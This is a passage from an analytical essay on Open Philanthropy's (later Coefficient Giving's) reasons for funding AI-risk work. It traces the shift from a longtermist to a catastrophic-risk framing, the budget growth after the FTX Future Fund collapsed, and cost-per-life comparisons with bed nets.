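AI risk's place in the long-termist bucket is also weak evidence that it needed a long-termist justification. In the same post, Karnofsky wrote that a big enough reduction in catastrophic risk "could be justified by its benefits for the current generation alone". One version of his near-termist worldview also let a donor count future generations, up to 10 to 100 times the number of people alive today. On Lewis's figures, the most pessimistic of the estimates compared earlier, AI risk would need a multiple of about 30 to beat bed nets,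 which is within that range, so it could pass this near-termist test.

But the buckets did change the standard an AI grant had to meet. Open Philanthropy had previously tried to judge all its causes by one standard, and now it would compare each grant only with others in the same bucket. Once AI risk was in the long-termist bucket, nobody had to show that an AI grant would do more for people alive today than bed nets would. The weight that Karnofsky and the funders gave to the future helped determine the size of that bucket, and so how much money AI could eventually receive.

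The forecast about transformative AI that had helped make AI a priority in 2016 also became an argument for giving long-termist causes a larger share of all the money. Karnofsky imagined the worldviews as people who could make deals. Before knowing how dangerous the coming century would be, the long-termist and the near-termist might have agreed that the long-termist would get more money if the danger turned out to be unusually high, and less if it turned out to be low. Karnofsky thought that if he was right about transformative AI, this was an unusually good time to influence the long-term future, so such a deal would favour the long-termist.

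### From "longtermist" back to "catastrophic risks"

For some years Open Philanthropy's spending did not match the plan. *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger, 2023) reports that about 70% of its funding through 2022 had gone to global health and wellbeing and 30% to longtermist areas, mainly because there were not enough good longtermist grants to make. This did not mean that Karnofsky had changed his mind. *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* shows that staff were already considering whether to hold money back for longtermist work, to which they expected to recommend large sums later.

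In 2021 the two sides got separate leaders. Open Philanthropy promoted Berger to co-chief executive in charge of most causes with "verifiable impact within our lifetimes", while Karnofsky focused on those meant to affect the very long-run future. Berger's side changed its name from "near-termist" to "Global Health and Wellbeing", and Karnofsky's remained "longtermist".

The same year, Karnofsky published his "most important century" essays. He argued that AI might speed up science enough for humanity to soon be able to spread through the galaxy, and that what people did in this century could shape that civilisation for a very long time. Good Ventures published a description of the essays as part of the worldview behind "Open Philanthropy's longtermist team". In the essays, the far future was plainly part of Karnofsky's case for working on AI, in a way it had not been in the posts of May 2016.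 But he wrote them five years after the decision, and for the general public, so they are better evidence of how he saw the work by then than of why he began it.

Open Philanthropy later dropped the longtermist label. It renamed its "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" team "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Berger still wrote of a longtermist portfolio in May 2023, but by March 2024 he was calling it "Global Catastrophic Risks".

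Other organisations were making similar changes. Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, mildly opposed the trend. He thought that talking about catastrophes instead of longtermism might attract more money to the same causes, but would neglect longtermist projects unrelated to catastrophes and worsen the effective altruism community's reasoning. If he was right about the money, an organisation could have good reason to change its label without changing its beliefs. Open Philanthropy was also returning to an older label, having listed AI under global catastrophic risks when Karnofsky made AI a priority.

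### Berger's reasons for spending more

Open Philanthropy's leadership changed at about the same time. Karnofsky went on leave in March 2023 to work directly on AI safety, and in July he announced his successor in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2023). Karnofsky left the organisation in April 2024 and later joined Anthropic.

Berger had spent years running the global health side, so some people wondered whether AI would now get less money. Moskovitz expected it to get more. He thought existential risk was underfunded even without longtermist calculations, because another big funder had disappeared and because he now expected powerful AI to arrive sooner.

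That funder was the Future Fund, which belonged to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and collapsed with it in late 2022, when the founder's fraud came to light. Open Philanthropy's own assets had fallen by about half that year, and its staff spent 2023 reconsidering how to divide what was left. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) explains why they decided that additional money should go to catastrophic risks if they could find good enough grants.

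One reason was that most of the health grants were about equally good and only just met Open Philanthropy's standard. When it had less money and had to raise the standard, many of them no longer qualified. The catastrophic risk grants varied much more, and some were so far above the standard that a small rise did not affect them.

The second reason was the loss of the Future Fund. Staff had expected the fund to give away tens of billions of dollars, and without it they expected less than half as much future money to go towards reducing catastrophic risks as they had before. They generally assumed that each 1% increase in a field's funding does about the same amount of good, whatever the total. On that assumption, halving the total doubles the good that one more dollar does.

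The third reason was that AI risk had become more tractable now that governments had begun to hold summits and set up AI safety institutes, yet few other philanthropists had started to fund work on it. Berger added that continued rapid progress had made him personally expect AI to transform the world more than he had before.

In 2014 Berger was more inclined than Karnofsky to defer to experts who were not worried about AI. Ten years later he favoured spending more on AI risk, and the only reasons he gave were developments in AI and changes in the money available. His change of mind shows that someone at the same organisation could reach a conclusion similar to Karnofsky's without saying that his values had changed, though it does not show what moved Karnofsky in 2016.

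### Coefficient Giving's AI budget

In October 2025 the AI programme changed its name from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI". According to Open Philanthropy's *AI Program Update* (2025), some people had taken the old name to mean that the organisation opposed AI or technology in general. Open Philanthropy still spent most of its AI money on preventing catastrophes, but it wanted room to fund work on AI's benefits as well. It gave three reasons for concentrating on catastrophes, none of which depends on concern for the distant future: markets neglect such work because everyone shares the benefit, competition encourages companies to spend too little on safety, and governments had been slow to respond.

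A month later the whole organisation was renamed Coefficient Giving. It had worked mostly for Good Ventures but had begun to manage money for groups of donors, including more than $125 million from a dozen partners to reduce lead poisoning. Its leaders doubted that the old brand still fitted. Its focus areas are now funds, including Navigating Transformative AI and a separate fund for other ways to reduce global catastrophic risks.

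Spending on AI has since risen very fast. The figures in this table come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), and the AI column covers technical safety, security and building up the field:

| Year | AI | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | on track for over $1 billion | over $150 million so far |

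In August 2026 alone, Open Philanthropy committed $352 million to AI, slightly more than in all of 2025 and more than eight times the five early grants combined. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reported that the organisation directed just over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, so AI received about a third of that year's total.

Grants are also much larger and quicker. The biggest so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving that will work on alignment. Twelve days after first talking to the staff, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got an initial $10 million for an institute to interest top mathematicians in AI safety. In 2016 a dozen reviewers helped decide whether to give MIRI $500,000, but most grants now need approval from only one person besides the investigator. This suits people who think they have only a few years to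 act, but it gives colleagues fewer chances to notice a mistake.

Coefficient Giving cited two main reasons for the increase. Many experts, and the head of its AI and biosecurity work, now thought transformative AI might come within a few years. It also expected new donors to enter the field and wanted organisations to be ready to use the new money well. It did not cite the interests of future generations. In the same year, it was also expanding its work on global health and farm animals.

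Leaders of the organisation have not agreed on whether the AI work needs longtermism, as Muehlhauser and Moskovitz's exchange in 2022 showed. The question becomes harder as the budget grows, because the best grants usually come first. At Lifland's figure of $4,500 per life, GiveWell's charities could save about 220,000 people with $1 billion, if they could use that much as effectively. The table shows how much of the danger the same $1 billion would have to remove to save as many of the roughly eight billion people alive today:

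| Chance that AI kills everyone | Share of the risk that $1 billion must remove |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1/3,600 |
| 1% | 1/360 |
| 0.1% | 1/36 |

Someone who believes the top row could defend Coefficient Giving's AI budget without counting people not yet born. To defend it using the bottom row, they would probably have to care about future generations or be very optimistic about what the grants can achieve.
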